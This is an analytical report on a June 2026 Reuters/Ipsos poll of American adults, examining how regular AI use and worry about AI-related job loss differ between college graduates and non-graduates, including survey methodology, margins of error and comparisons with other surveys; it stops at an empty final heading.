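# AI use and job fears by education in the June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll

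## What did the poll ask, and what did it find?

In June 2026 the news agency Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,531 adults in the United States about politics, the war in Iran, space travel and artificial intelligence (AI). Half of graduates (adults with at least a bachelor's degree) said that they regularly use AI, compared with 34% of non-graduates. But concern about jobs differed little between the groups. Overall, 53% of adults were concerned that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, and Reuters, in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household* (2026), described that worry as "spread fairly evenly" by age, gender and education level. This is surprising because graduates' greater use of AI might have made them more worried, since they see up close what it can do, or less worried, since they have learned to benefit from it.

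The poll came when layoffs linked to AI and public unease about the technology were in the news, but national job figures still looked healthy. In May, the software firm Intuit told its staff that it would lay off 17% of its workforce worldwide, in part to concentrate on its AI plans. The same month, University of Arizona students booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as he talked about AI at their graduation ceremony. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that skepticism among adults under 30 had been making headlines. Konduparty (2026), writing about the poll for the news site American Bazaar, linked to a report that the country had added 172,000 jobs in May while unemployment held steady. Reuters cautioned that many of the announced cuts were at technology firms and that nobody could yet tell whether the wider job market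 would suffer.

### How Ipsos ran the poll

Ipsos ran the poll online from June 3 to June 8. The respondents came from its KnowledgePanel, a group of about 60,000 people in some 52,000 households who have agreed to take surveys regularly. People can join only by invitation. According to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025), the company picks home addresses at random from the US Postal Service's list of residential delivery points, mails an invitation with a dollar in it, and telephones some of the households that do not reply. It gives homes without internet access a free tablet and data plan. Ipsos draws a new sample from the panel for each survey.

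Recruiting by address matters more than usual for a question about using AI. Many online polls rely on volunteers, and Ipsos cites 2011 research by DiSogra and colleagues, which found that people who volunteer for such panels are keener than the general public to try new products. A poll of volunteers would therefore quite likely overestimate how many people use AI. Recruiting by address doesn't fully solve this problem, since people can still throw the letter away, but it brings in households that would never have looked for a survey, including some that were not online. Ipsos recruits Spanish speakers to the panel but ran this survey only in English, which excluded those who could answer only in Spanish.

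No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters correct for the differences by weighting. If graduates made up 40% of respondents but only 36% of all adults, for example, the pollster would count each graduate as slightly less than one person and each non-graduate as slightly more. Ipsos weighted the June sample by gender and age, race and ethnicity, region, metropolitan status, household income, education, party and vote in 2024, taking most of its targets from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. It divided education into five levels, from less than high school to a master's degree or higher. Weighting by education helps here because graduates use AI more, and a sample with too many of them would have overstated national use.

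Weighting cannot remove the luck of the draw. Had Ipsos happened to pick a different 4,531 people, every percentage would have come out slightly different, and the margin of error describes how different. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 samples in 100 would give a figure within the margin of what a survey of every adult would have found. For a percentage near 50, the margin in a simple random sample of *n* people is

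1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*),

which for 4,531 people comes to 1.46 percentage points. Weighting widens this a little, because a sample in which some answers count for more than others carries less information than its size suggests. Pollsters call the widening a design effect. According to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, design effects can enlarge the margin substantially. In this poll the effect was small, 1.05, and multiplying 1.46 by the square root of 1.05 gives the 1.5 points that Ipsos states. Reuters printed 2 points, which is the same number rounded to a whole one.

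The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. It is 2.7 points for the 1,338 Democrats in the sample, 2.6 for the 1,463 Republicans and 2.4 for the 1,730 independents and others. Ipsos doesn't give a margin for graduates or non-graduates.

A margin of error covers only chance. It doesn't account for people who never join panels, or who read a question differently from the way its writer meant it. The best available check on the first problem is *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel*, in which Coopersmith, Tyson and colleagues (2026) compared samples from the panel with large government surveys on subjects such as housing, cars, health and volunteering. With the panel's standard methods, the results differed from the official ones by 2.2 points on average. The researchers all work for Ipsos, and none of the subjects was AI or job loss, so this is decent evidence about the panel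 but only indirect evidence about these questions. They also warned that weighting by both a detailed measure of party and the 2024 vote might add some bias, and the June poll does this. But even the worst combination they tried was off by only 2.4 points on average, so the effect on a 16-point gap in AI use is probably slight.

### The question about using AI

Ipsos (2026) published the poll's question wording, overall results and method in a document called a topline, which is a better guide to the findings than any news story. The AI questions come late in its 35 pages, after long sections on President Trump, the Epstein files and NASA. They directly follow three questions on data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Respondents had just said whether they would accept a data center in their own community (57% were opposed). That may have made some of them more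 critical of AI, though graduates and non-graduates answered the same questionnaire.

Ipsos then presented four statements and asked: "How well do each of the following statements describe your own views or experiences?" One of the four was "I regularly use Artificial Intelligence (AI)". The answers were:

| How well the statement describes the respondent | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Extremely well | 6% |
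| Very well | 9% |
| Somewhat well | 25% |
| Not too well | 26% |
| Not at all well | 32% |
| Skipped the question | 3% |

Adding the first three rows gives the 40% whom Reuters reported as regular users. (The column adds up to 101% because Ipsos rounds each figure to a whole number.)

"Regular use" in this poll is a self-description. Ipsos did not define "regularly" or "AI", and did not ask how often people use AI, for what, or whether at work or at home. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe every Sunday could fairly answer "somewhat well", which counts as regular use, or "not too well", which does not. Most of the 40% counted as regular users answered "somewhat well". Only 15% of adults said that the statement described them very or extremely well, and that group is probably closer to what most readers picture as regular users.

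The 58% who picked one of the two lower answers are just as mixed a group. The 26% who said "not too well" may include plenty of occasional AI users. The 32% who said "not at all well" are the clearest non-users, but even some of them may use AI without noticing, for instance when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above its results.

### The question about losing work

For the second item, Ipsos changed the format and asked, "How concerned are you, if at all, with the following?" Respondents rated their concern about four things: the possibility that AI "will put me or someone in my household out of work", the possibility that AI will eliminate jobs in some professions, the increased use of AI in general, and the possibility that AI's electricity use will make power more expensive.

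| | Own household out of work | Jobs lost in some professions | Increased use of AI | Dearer electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 27% | 41% | 38% | 48% |
| Somewhat concerned | 25% | 33% | 35% | 28% |
| Not very concerned | 22% | 13% | 13% | 9% |
| Not at all concerned | 15% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| Not sure | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Skipped | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| **Concerned, total** | **53%** | **75%** | **73%** | **77%** |
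| **Not concerned, total** | **37%** | **17%** | **18%** | **12%** |

In the first column, 27 and 25 add up to 52, but Ipsos reports 53, again because of rounding. For example, exact shares of 27.4% and 25.3% would round to 27 and 25, but their sum, 52.7, would round to 53.

Reuters chose the word "fear", and "household job fear" is a convenient name for being somewhat or very concerned on this item, but the question itself is milder. It is about concern over a possibility, with no time frame, and respondents could be concerned without thinking the loss likely. It also includes the jobs of others in the household, so a retired woman who lives with a son in accounting could truthfully say she is very concerned. It covers only being put out of work, not lower pay or a duller job. Still, about half of the people behind the 53% picked the strongest answer available, so the mild wording does not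 fully explain the result.

Reuters made one error in its story, writing that some 37% "did not worry about this at all". In the topline, that 37% combines the 22% who were "not very concerned" with the 15% who were "not at all concerned". Konduparty correctly wrote that 37% were not concerned. The Reuters wording makes the group with no concern look more than twice as large as it was. Nearly twice as many adults were very concerned as were not at all concerned, and another 47% were in between, either somewhat or not very concerned.

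Three quarters of respondents were concerned about jobs in some professions, 22 points more than were concerned about a job in their own household. So at least about a fifth of adults were concerned about other people's jobs but not about one in their own household. 73% were uneasy about AI in general, and Reuters noted that the figure was 68% in a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll. The most common of the four concerns was the electricity bill.

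Fewer Americans were enthusiastic about AI's growth than used AI regularly. One of the earlier statements in the poll was that rapid growth in the use of AI "is mainly a good thing for the country". Only 36% said that this described their own view at least somewhat well, including just 9% who said very or extremely well. Another 61% said that it described their view not too well or not at all well. This is the same imprecise scale as the one for use, and someone who answers "not too well" may be undecided about AI rather than hostile to it. Still, few Americans seemed eager for AI to spread fast, and many who used it were not eager either. Even if all of the 36% were regular users, a few percent of adults would still be regular users who do not share the view.

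### What is public, and what rests on Reuters

The 50% and 34% figures do not appear in the topline. Comparing groups requires a crosstab, a table that splits the answers to a question by education, age, party or some other trait. Ipsos published crosstabs by party for every AI question, but none by education, age or gender. The party tables show that regular AI use hardly varies by party (38% of Democrats, 41% of Republicans, 39% of independents and others), but household job fear is more common among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (47%). Public Wise's *Research 101 How to Read a Poll* advises readers to ask what the missing tables might reveal when a topline comes without crosstabs, and here those tables contain the figures that make the poll interesting.

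Ipsos released the results in stages. When Reuters ran its story on job fears on June 10, the topline from Ipsos (2026) covered regular use and three of the four concerns, and marked the remaining AI questions as held for future release. A second Reuters story, by Volcovici and Lange, reported the data center results on June 11, and the fullest version of the topline includes the other AI answers. These later releases added no breakdown by education. The Ipsos (2026) web page for the poll describes the method again but has no tables by education in its text, and as of early December 2026 neither company appears to have published any elsewhere.

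For the use figures, a rough check is possible all the same. If 50% of graduates and 34% of non-graduates use AI regularly, and 40% of everybody does, then graduates must make up about 37.5% of the weighted sample, because

0.375 × 50 + 0.625 × 34 = 40.

Allowing for rounding in all three percentages, the share could be between 31% and 44%. That range is plausible for American adults, so the split Reuters reported is consistent with the total Ipsos published. This check can detect only large errors.

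Nobody outside Reuters and Ipsos can do the same for job fears, because Reuters gave no percentages by education, age or gender. It gave only the phrase "fairly evenly", which a reporter could reasonably use for a gap of one percentage point or five.

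## How large is the education gap in AI use, and what produces it?

The gap between the 50% of graduates and the 34% of non-graduates who said they regularly use AI is too large to put down to chance. If graduates made up about 37.5% of the respondents, as they apparently did of the weighted sample, there were some 1,700 of them and 2,831 non-graduates. With the poll's design effect of 1.05, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is

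1.96 × √(1.05 × (0.50 × 0.50 / 1,700 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 2,831)),

or 3 percentage points. A survey of every adult would very probably have found a gap of between 13 and 19 points, give or take another point for rounding. It is harder to say what kind of use the gap consists of.

### What people may mean by "regularly"

Most regular users chose the "somewhat well" answer. Reuters reported only one figure for each education group, so it is unclear whether graduates are ahead mainly in that answer or also in the stronger ones.

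Other surveys suggest that people who answered "somewhat well" may use AI very little. In an April 2026 poll for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked people who had used an AI service in the past week how many days they had used one. About a third (34%) had used one on a single day, 49% on two to five days, and only 16% nearly every day. Even on their busiest day, 62% had used it for just one or two quick tasks.

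*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots such as ChatGPT and about a quarter use them daily. The 40% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll falls between those two figures, so many people who use AI about once a week probably count themselves as regular users. Pew also found that 16% use chatbots several times a day or more, close to the 15% who told Ipsos that "regularly" using AI described them very or extremely well. The match is encouraging, though the two groups may not be the same sort of people.

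Like "regularly", "AI" can mean different things to different people. Nearly four in ten adults told Pew that they interact with AI at least several times a day, more than twice the share who use chatbots that often. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and about a third own a smart speaker. Someone who counts search summaries or smart speakers as AI could truthfully say they use it regularly without ever having opened a chatbot.

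This could make the education gap look bigger than it is, if graduates are better at noticing AI. There is some evidence that they are. Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, a study for the Phoenix Center, a policy institute in Washington, cite an analysis by Wang, Zhou and Liu of 10,087 adults whom Pew surveyed in 2022. More educated people were better at picking out everyday products that contain AI. (Ford and Ford doubt the exact numbers, because of the statistical method, but think the direction may be right.)

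On the other hand, people may judge their AI use against that of the people around them. A consultant who uses AI twice a week might not call that regular if everyone else in the office uses it hourly, while a home health aide who uses it just as often might. If so, the poll understates the gap. Neither effect can be measured from the published results, so surveys that asked people what they had actually done are a better check.

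### Surveys of behavior

The Census Bureau asked about AI in June 2025 but didn't release the data until April 2026. Its *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) gives the sample as about 30,000 households. Ford and Ford analyzed the 7,209 usable responses. Among adults with no college education, 42% lived in a household where someone had used AI in the previous two months. The share was 55% for those with some college or an associate's degree, 71% for those with a bachelor's degree and 80% for those with a graduate or professional degree. Weighting these figures by group size gives about 75% for adults with at least a bachelor's degree and 48% for those without one, a gap of 27 points.

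This is a broad definition of use. It counts a retired plumber whose grandson lives with him and does homework with ChatGPT, as well as anyone who used AI built into another product. Asking about households may also widen the measured gap, since graduates often live with other graduates. But the figures by education level show that non-graduates are a varied group. Using the same Census data, Bailey (2026) reports in *Who Benefits From AI?* that only 33% of adults without a high school diploma had used AI.

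Pew has asked a more demanding question, whether workers do at least some of their work with AI. In 2024, 20% of graduates and 13% of other workers did. In 2025 the figures were 28% and 16%.

| Measure | Graduates | Non-graduates | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call themselves regular users, June 2026 | 50% | 34% | 16 | 1.5 |
| Used AI in the household in past two months, June 2025 | 75% | 48% | 27 | 1.6 |
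| Do at least some of their work with AI, 2025 | 28% | 16% | 12 | 1.8 |
| Do at least some of their work with AI, 2024 | 20% | 13% | 7 | 1.5 |

The gap in percentage points depends heavily on how much AI use a person must report to count as a user. The ratio varies less, with graduates between one and a half and just under two times as likely as non-graduates to use AI on each of these measures. The 16-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is real and of an ordinary size, but a stricter or looser question would have produced a different number.

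Chatbot use also rises with income. Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income adults use chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 66% of upper-income adults. Graduates earn more on average, so the income and education gaps partly overlap.

In a June 2025 survey, graduates were nearly three times as likely as people with a high school education to use AI at work, but only about one and a half times as likely to use it in private life. Alikhani, Harris and Patnaik surveyed 1,163 adults for Brookings, a think tank. The EDU Ledger reported that 33% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree used AI professionally, compared with 20% of those with some college and 12% of those with a high school education. For personal use, the figures were 67% for graduates and 46% for people with a high school education, according to Ford and Ford's summary of the survey.

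More recent Census Bureau figures also show a large education gap in AI use at work. In March 2026 the Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI for any of 11 tasks on the job, and 55% had. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree or more had used it to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 25% of those with some college and 16% of those with a high school education or less. The gap appears even when the question is about a specific task, which leaves less room for people to disagree about what "AI" or "regularly" means.

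The difference was smaller among people who already used AI at work. In that group, 75% of graduates had used it at least once in the past week, compared with 62% of those with some college and 59% of those with a high school education or less. The education gap at work therefore comes mostly from whether people use AI at all, and less from how often they use it.

### How much of the gap comes from people's jobs

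An obvious explanation is that graduates are more likely to have desk jobs. Much of what AI does well is reading, writing and analysis, which take up more of an accountant's day than a roofer's.

The most detailed evidence comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by the economists Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). They surveyed about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, asking about their use of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which of those AI regularly helped with. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 62% of all adults in the age range used it for something. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, so the overall levels of use could be a little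 high, but comparisons between occupations should be less affected.

Generative AI use at work varies widely by occupation, and most of the occupations with the highest use usually require a degree, unlike most of those with the lowest. About 79% of software developers use it, as do 80% of personal financial advisors and 80% of chief executives, compared with 14% of janitors, 11% of fast food workers and 10% of house painters. Use also varies by task. Among workers who read documents for technical information, 61% use AI to help, but no one in the sample who drives trucks or other vehicles for work uses it for the driving.

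Desk work is only part of the story, however. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with what they would expect from each occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. Many clerical jobs fell far short:

| Occupation | Use expected from exposure | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
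| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |

All of these people work with information, and many of them have no degree. Bick and colleagues suggest that fixed procedures, privacy rules and limits on using confidential data hold back their use of AI, and that weaker technical skills or less reason to use it may too. Workers who use AI more than expected tend to have a lot of freedom in how they work. A chief executive can try a chatbot without asking anyone, while a bank teller handling a customer's account probably can't. So graduates may have an advantage because more of their tasks suit AI and they have more say over how they do them.

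How much of the education gap do these differences explain? Bick and colleagues report that a worker's detailed occupation accounts for just under 18% of the variation in who uses AI at work. That may sound as if jobs matter little, but the right comparison is with education, which accounts for far less. When one group is at 50% and another at 34%, there are still plenty of users and non-users in both. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of the variation in regular use that lies between graduates and non-graduates is only

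0.375 × 0.625 × 0.16² / (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.025,

or 2.5%. Differences between occupations could therefore produce the whole education gap and still leave most of the variation among individuals unexplained.

Ideal evidence would compare AI use among graduates and non-graduates in the same occupation. Bick and colleagues come close by comparing workers who perform the same task. The task accounted for 11.2% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this only to 12.7%. They conclude that most differences between individuals lie within demographic groups rather than between them.

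This suggests that graduates and non-graduates who do the same work differ less in their use of AI than the headline gap implies. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the entire 16-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll accounts for only 2.5% of variation. An extra 1.5% could therefore include a difference of several points by education among people doing the same task. The calculation also combines education with three other traits, so it gives no separate figure for education.

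Jobs also cannot directly explain AI use outside work or among retired people, both of which the Reuters/Ipsos poll covered. They may have an indirect effect, though. Bick and colleagues found signs that people who learn to use AI for one thing go on to use it for others. Workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users did, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and number of tasks, although this could just mean that enthusiasts start early.

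To get around this, the economists looked at workers whose other tasks happened to be ones most people use AI for. Suppose two employees in the same broad line of work both schedule meetings, but one also analyzes data and the other greets visitors. The first has more reason to have picked up AI already. By this method, a worker who used AI for 10 percentage points more of their other tasks was about 5 points more likely to use it for the task in question. The result assumes that keen AI users did not seek out the jobs with the most suitable tasks, which is debatable. Bick and colleagues also found that factors that push workers toward AI at work predict more use outside it. If they are right, part of the gap in personal use also starts at work, as people who learned to use a chatbot for reports try it for holiday plans.

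### Income, age and working from home

Ford and Ford used the Census data from June 2025 to compare people who differed in education but were alike in household income, age, sex, race, telework and whether they lived in a metropolitan area. Compared with people with no college education, those with some college were 8 points more likely to live in a household that used AI, those with a bachelor's degree 15 points more likely, and those with a graduate degree 26 points more likely. Without adjusting for those other characteristics, the differences were 14, 29 and 38 points.

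Averaging these results by group size, as before, leaves a gap of about 16 points between graduates and non-graduates. Roughly three fifths of the original 27-point gap therefore remains among people who are similar in these other ways. The match with the 16-point gap in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is a coincidence.

The remaining 16 points include differences in occupation as well as any effect of education itself, because Ford and Ford did not hold occupation constant. Telework partly stands in for occupation, since people who can work from home mostly have desk jobs, and teleworkers were 13 points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar people. But a teacher and a hotel cleaner both go in to work, so adjusting for telework does not account for the difference between their jobs. Adjusting for income may also remove part of education's effect, since a degree often leads to a higher income,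 which can pay for a better laptop or an AI subscription.

Income seems to matter in its own right. Households with $25,000 to $50,000 a year did not clearly differ from those with less, but AI use was higher from $50,000 upward. Households with $150,000 or more were 21 percentage points more likely to use AI than the poorest ones, other things equal. Among people whose households already used AI, income had little to do with how many purposes they used it for, but those with a bachelor's degree used it for about 19% more purposes than those with no college education. Cost is probably not the main obstacle, since use did not clearly rise with income below $50,000 and the basic versions of most chatbots are free.

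Age strongly affects use but probably has a modest effect on the education gap. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. For age to produce the education gap, non-graduates would have to be much older than graduates. Older Americans are somewhat less likely to have degrees, which raises the average age of non-graduates, but many of the youngest adults haven't finished their degrees yet, which lowers it. A 20-year-old college student who uses ChatGPT every day, for example, counts as a non-graduate.

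### Employers and personal choice

Workers were much more likely to use AI if their employers encouraged it or provided the tools, according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries. Training made little difference. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the European countries. Differences in the mix of workers and firms accounted for 55% of this gap between the United States and Europe, with occupation, industry and firm size mattering more than demographics. Together with employer encouragement, these differences accounted for nearly all of it.

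That comparison is between countries, not education groups, and it shows only a correlation. Employers may encourage AI use most where AI is already useful. Still, encouragement probably matters within the United States too, and office employers have more reason to offer it than restaurants do.

But many people don't wait for their employers to provide AI. In the April poll for Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that only a third of those who use AI for work use a service their employer provides. Half rely entirely on free access or their own subscriptions. An employer's ban may be a bigger obstacle than its failure to buy a license. Ford and Ford cite Humlum and Vestergaard's survey of 100,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations, in which employers' restrictions and a need for training were the main barriers to using ChatGPT among those who didn't. Telling the workers what AI could do changed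 their beliefs but had little effect on whether they used it.

Some people don't use AI because they don't want to. Gottfried and colleagues asked adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. Fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use chatbots as a major reason. Roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use one in the next 12 months, and 40% said it was not at all likely.

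Ford and Ford's results suggest that greater opposition to AI does not explain why non-graduates are less likely to use it. About a third of the non-users who gave a clear answer had actively opted out of AI. There was no statistically significant difference in this share between graduates and non-graduates, although the estimates are imprecise.

Lack of interest is also hard to separate from work. A roofer who says that chatbots don't interest him may dislike them or may have no use for them in his job, and his survey answer would be the same in either case. Most plausibly, jobs produce most of the education gap in AI use at work and some of the gap at home, and income adds to both. The rest may come from skills, confidence and habits that people gained at college or already had when they arrived. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each factor contributes.

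### Whether the gap is growing

The gap appears to have widened up to late 2025. In Pew's surveys of workers, it grew from 7 points in 2024 to 12 in 2025, as use rose by 8 points among graduates and only 3 among everyone else. Figures on personal use in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organization at the University of Chicago, are less steady:

| Personal use of AI | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
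|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or more | 59% | 68% | 78% |
| Some college | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| High school or less | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows went from 20 points to 17 and then to 28. But NORC surveyed only 1,090 to 1,245 people each time. If each of these two groups had about 400 people, chance alone could move the gap by around 10 points between surveys. Use clearly rose among graduates, but the widening of the gap could be due to chance.

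Nobody appears to have published figures by education from the same question in both 2025 and late 2026, so it is not yet clear whether the gap changed in 2026. The Census Bureau asked about households in June 2025 and about workers' tasks in March 2026. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from a single poll, and comparing them with the 27-point Census gap from a year earlier would not show that non-graduates are catching up.

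The gender gap in chatbot use depends on whether surveys ask about any use or daily use. In 2024, the share who used chatbots was 11 points higher among men than among women. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 50% of men and 47% of women used them, though Pew had changed the wording of the question since 2024. The gap in daily use was larger, at 27% of men and 20% of women. If the education gap follows the same path, non-graduates could catch up with graduates on any use of AI long before they catch up on regular use.

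## How even is the fear, and what could the poll have missed?

Even without percentages by education, we can work out roughly how large a gap Reuters' phrase "fairly evenly" could cover, and whether a question about households would have picked up a difference between individuals.

### How large a gap could chance hide?

Assume again that the sample contained about 1,700 graduates and 2,830 non-graduates. If 53% of each group were concerned, the standard error of the difference between them (roughly, how far apart chance typically puts two groups that are really the same) would be

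√(1.05 × 0.53 × 0.47 × (1 / 1,700 + 1 / 2,830)) = 0.0157,

or 1.57 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 3.1 points on the difference.

By the same method, the 16-point gap in regular use is about ten standard errors wide. A gap of 2 or 3 points in fear would be less than two, and could easily turn up in a sample even if graduates and non-graduates nationwide were equally afraid.

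Sampling error can also hide a real gap. If the true gap between graduates and non-graduates were 3 points, a poll of this size would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference, compared with nearly 90% if the gap were 5 points. So if Reuters saw almost identical percentages for the two groups, the poll is strong evidence against a fear gap anywhere near 16 points but weak evidence against one of 2 or 3.

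The national total of 53% doesn't show whether graduates or non-graduates were more concerned. The total would be the same if 56% of graduates and 51% of non-graduates were concerned, or if the figures were 50% and 55%.

Two groups can also have the same total but very different levels of worry. The party figures that Ipsos published show how much the split between "very" and "somewhat" concerned can matter:

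| Concern that AI will put someone in the household out of work | Democrats | Republicans | Independents and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 35% | 21% | 27% |
| Somewhat concerned | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Not very concerned | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Not at all concerned | 12% | 21% | 13% |
| Not sure | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Skipped | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans were somewhat concerned, so the 14-point difference between the parties comes entirely from people who were very concerned.

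Something similar could be true of education without showing in the totals. In an invented example, 23% of graduates are very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned, compared with 30% and 22% of non-graduates. The totals would be fairly even, at 54% and 52%, and the national figures would match the ones Ipsos published. But non-graduates would be 7 percentage points more likely to be very concerned. There is no particular reason to think these numbers are right, but nothing public rules them out.

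Among people who gave a clear answer, 66% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 51% of Republicans were concerned, so independents were closer to Democrats. Independents look closer to Republicans in the table, with 51% concerned, because the table also counts people who were unsure or skipped the question. They made up 15% of independents, about twice the share in either party.

Non-graduates may have been unsure more often than graduates. Gottfried and colleagues found that 27% of lower-income adults were not sure how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, compared with 11% of upper-income adults. If, for example, 93% of graduates and 88% of non-graduates answered the Reuters/Ipsos question, and 53% of everyone in each group were concerned, then the concerned shares among those who answered would be 57% and 60%. The headline figures would not show this small gap.

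### What the word "household" does to the answers

The question covered everyone in the household, so it is hard to tell whose job people had in mind. This wording can hide a difference between men and women.

Asking about job fears across a household can hide a gap between men and women. Suppose 40% of men and 30% of women fear for their own jobs, everyone lives in a couple made up of one man and one woman, and each partner's fear is independent of the other's. The chance that neither partner is afraid is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so 58% of couples have at least one partner who is afraid. If people say yes when either partner is afraid, 58% of men and 58% of women will say yes, despite the 10-point gap in fear for their own jobs.

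If frightened people tend to live with each other, the two fears aren't independent and fewer than 58% of households will contain a frightened person, but men and women will still report the same figure. This assumes that couples know and share each other's worries. A wife might worry about her husband's job when he doesn't, and if women were generally quicker to worry than men, some gender gap would remain.

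Now give the 40% to graduates and the 30% to non-graduates. Fear is present in 64% of couples with two graduates (1 − 0.6²), 51% of couples with two non-graduates (1 − 0.7²) and 58% of mixed couples. What the poll would find depends on who lives with whom. To keep the arithmetic simple, let half of all adults be graduates:

| Couples with the same education | Graduates reporting household fear | Non-graduates reporting household fear | Gap in points |
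|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Half (pairing at random) | 61% | 54.5% | 6.5 |
| Three quarters | 62.5% | 52.75% | 9.75 |
| All | 64% | 51% | 13 |

Couples with different education levels contribute the same 58% to both education groups, so only couples with matching education produce a gap. The gap is therefore 13 points multiplied by the share of couples who match. A couple of one man and one woman never matches on gender, so the gender gap fell to zero.

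American couples often have the same level of education. *New Data Show Characteristics of Opposite-Sex Couples Who Lived Together in 2025* (Buck and Hemez, 2026), from the Census Bureau, reports that this was true of 59% of those couples. *Homogamy in U.S. Marriages, 2022* (Loo, 2024) found a similar 55% among couples married for more than a year. Both figures probably understate how often partners either both have a degree or both lack one. For example, a husband who finished high school and a wife who spent a year at college have different levels of education, but both are non-graduates.

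Figures on degrees alone are higher. Pew Research Center's *College grads in U.S. tend to partner with each other* reports that 81% of graduates aged 25 to 64 who headed a household with a partner in 2019 had a partner who was also a graduate. The survey treated the man as the head in every opposite-sex couple, so the figure mostly describes men. The share is lower for women. In *Will college educated women find someone to marry?*, Chambers, Goldman and Winkelmann (2025) found that about half of graduate women marry a graduate man, a quarter marry a non-graduate and a quarter stay single, so about two thirds of those who marry choose another graduate.

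Three quarters is therefore a reasonable guess for how often couples match, and it gives a household gap of almost 10 points, close to the gap in fear for people's own jobs. Mixed couples shrink the gap, but having two jobs to worry about instead of one widens it, and in this example the two effects roughly cancel. A poll with a margin of 3 points would easily detect a gap that large. So the household wording could explain why fear looked even between men and women, but it is a poor explanation for why fear looked even by education.

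### People who live alone, and homes where nobody works

The Census Bureau (2025) counted 39.7 million one-person households, 29% of the total. For people who live alone, a question about the household is a question about themselves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Families by presence and relationship of employed members and family type* counted 62.6 million married-couple families in 2025, so about one person lives alone for every three who live with a spouse. If those were the only two groups, a 10-point gender gap in fear for one's own job would shrink to about 2.4 points in the household question rather than to zero. Chance could easily hide a gap that small. Men and women may therefore differ quite a lot in how much they fear for their own jobs, even though the poll showed them about even.

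Many people who live alone are past working age. Bowling Green State University's *Living Arrangements by Age Among U.S. Adults Aged 50+, 2024* puts the share living alone at about 32% for women aged 65 and over and 20% for men. A retiree who lives alone has no job in the household for AI to take. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that nobody was employed in 20.9% of married-couple families in 2025, only one spouse was employed in 23.4%, and both were in 49.1%. The example with two worried workers therefore describes only about half of married couples. Where one spouse works, husband and wife are thinking about the same job, so the gender gap still disappears, but there is no second job to widen the gap by education.

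The 53% would also be higher if it left out adults in homes where nobody works. If a fifth of adults lived in such homes and none of them were concerned, 66% of everyone else would be concerned. That 66% is an upper limit, since some retirees were presumably thinking of a son's or daughter's job, or of going back to work.

This could hide a difference by education, because older Americans are somewhat less likely to have degrees. Suppose that 22% of non-graduates and 17% of graduates live in homes where nobody works, and again that none of them report fear. If 53% of each group report fear overall, the shares among people in homes where someone works would be 68% for non-graduates and 64% for graduates. Ipsos published no results by employment, so the real figures could differ.

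Marriage rates could mislead in a similar way. NBER's *Gender Disparities in College Enrollment and Marriage Patterns* (2026) reports that 71% of graduate women born in 1980 were married in middle age, compared with 52% of women without a degree. Graduates are therefore more likely to have a spouse's job to worry about too. If 35% of all workers feared for their own jobs, regardless of education, 58% of people in two-worker couples would report household fear, but only 35% of workers living alone would. If the women's marriage rates applied to all workers and everyone unmarried lived alone, household fear would be about 4 points higher among graduates than non-graduates, even though both groups were equally likely to fear for their own jobs.

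Both effects would make household fear understate non-graduates' fear for each job, so an even result could mean that non-graduates are slightly more worried per job than graduates. But the adjustments are a few points at most in these examples, and they rest on crude assumptions. Many unmarried people live with a partner, a parent or a roommate who works. The Census Bureau reports that 58% of adults aged 18 to 24 lived in their parents' home in 2025.

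### Why education cannot explain the party gap

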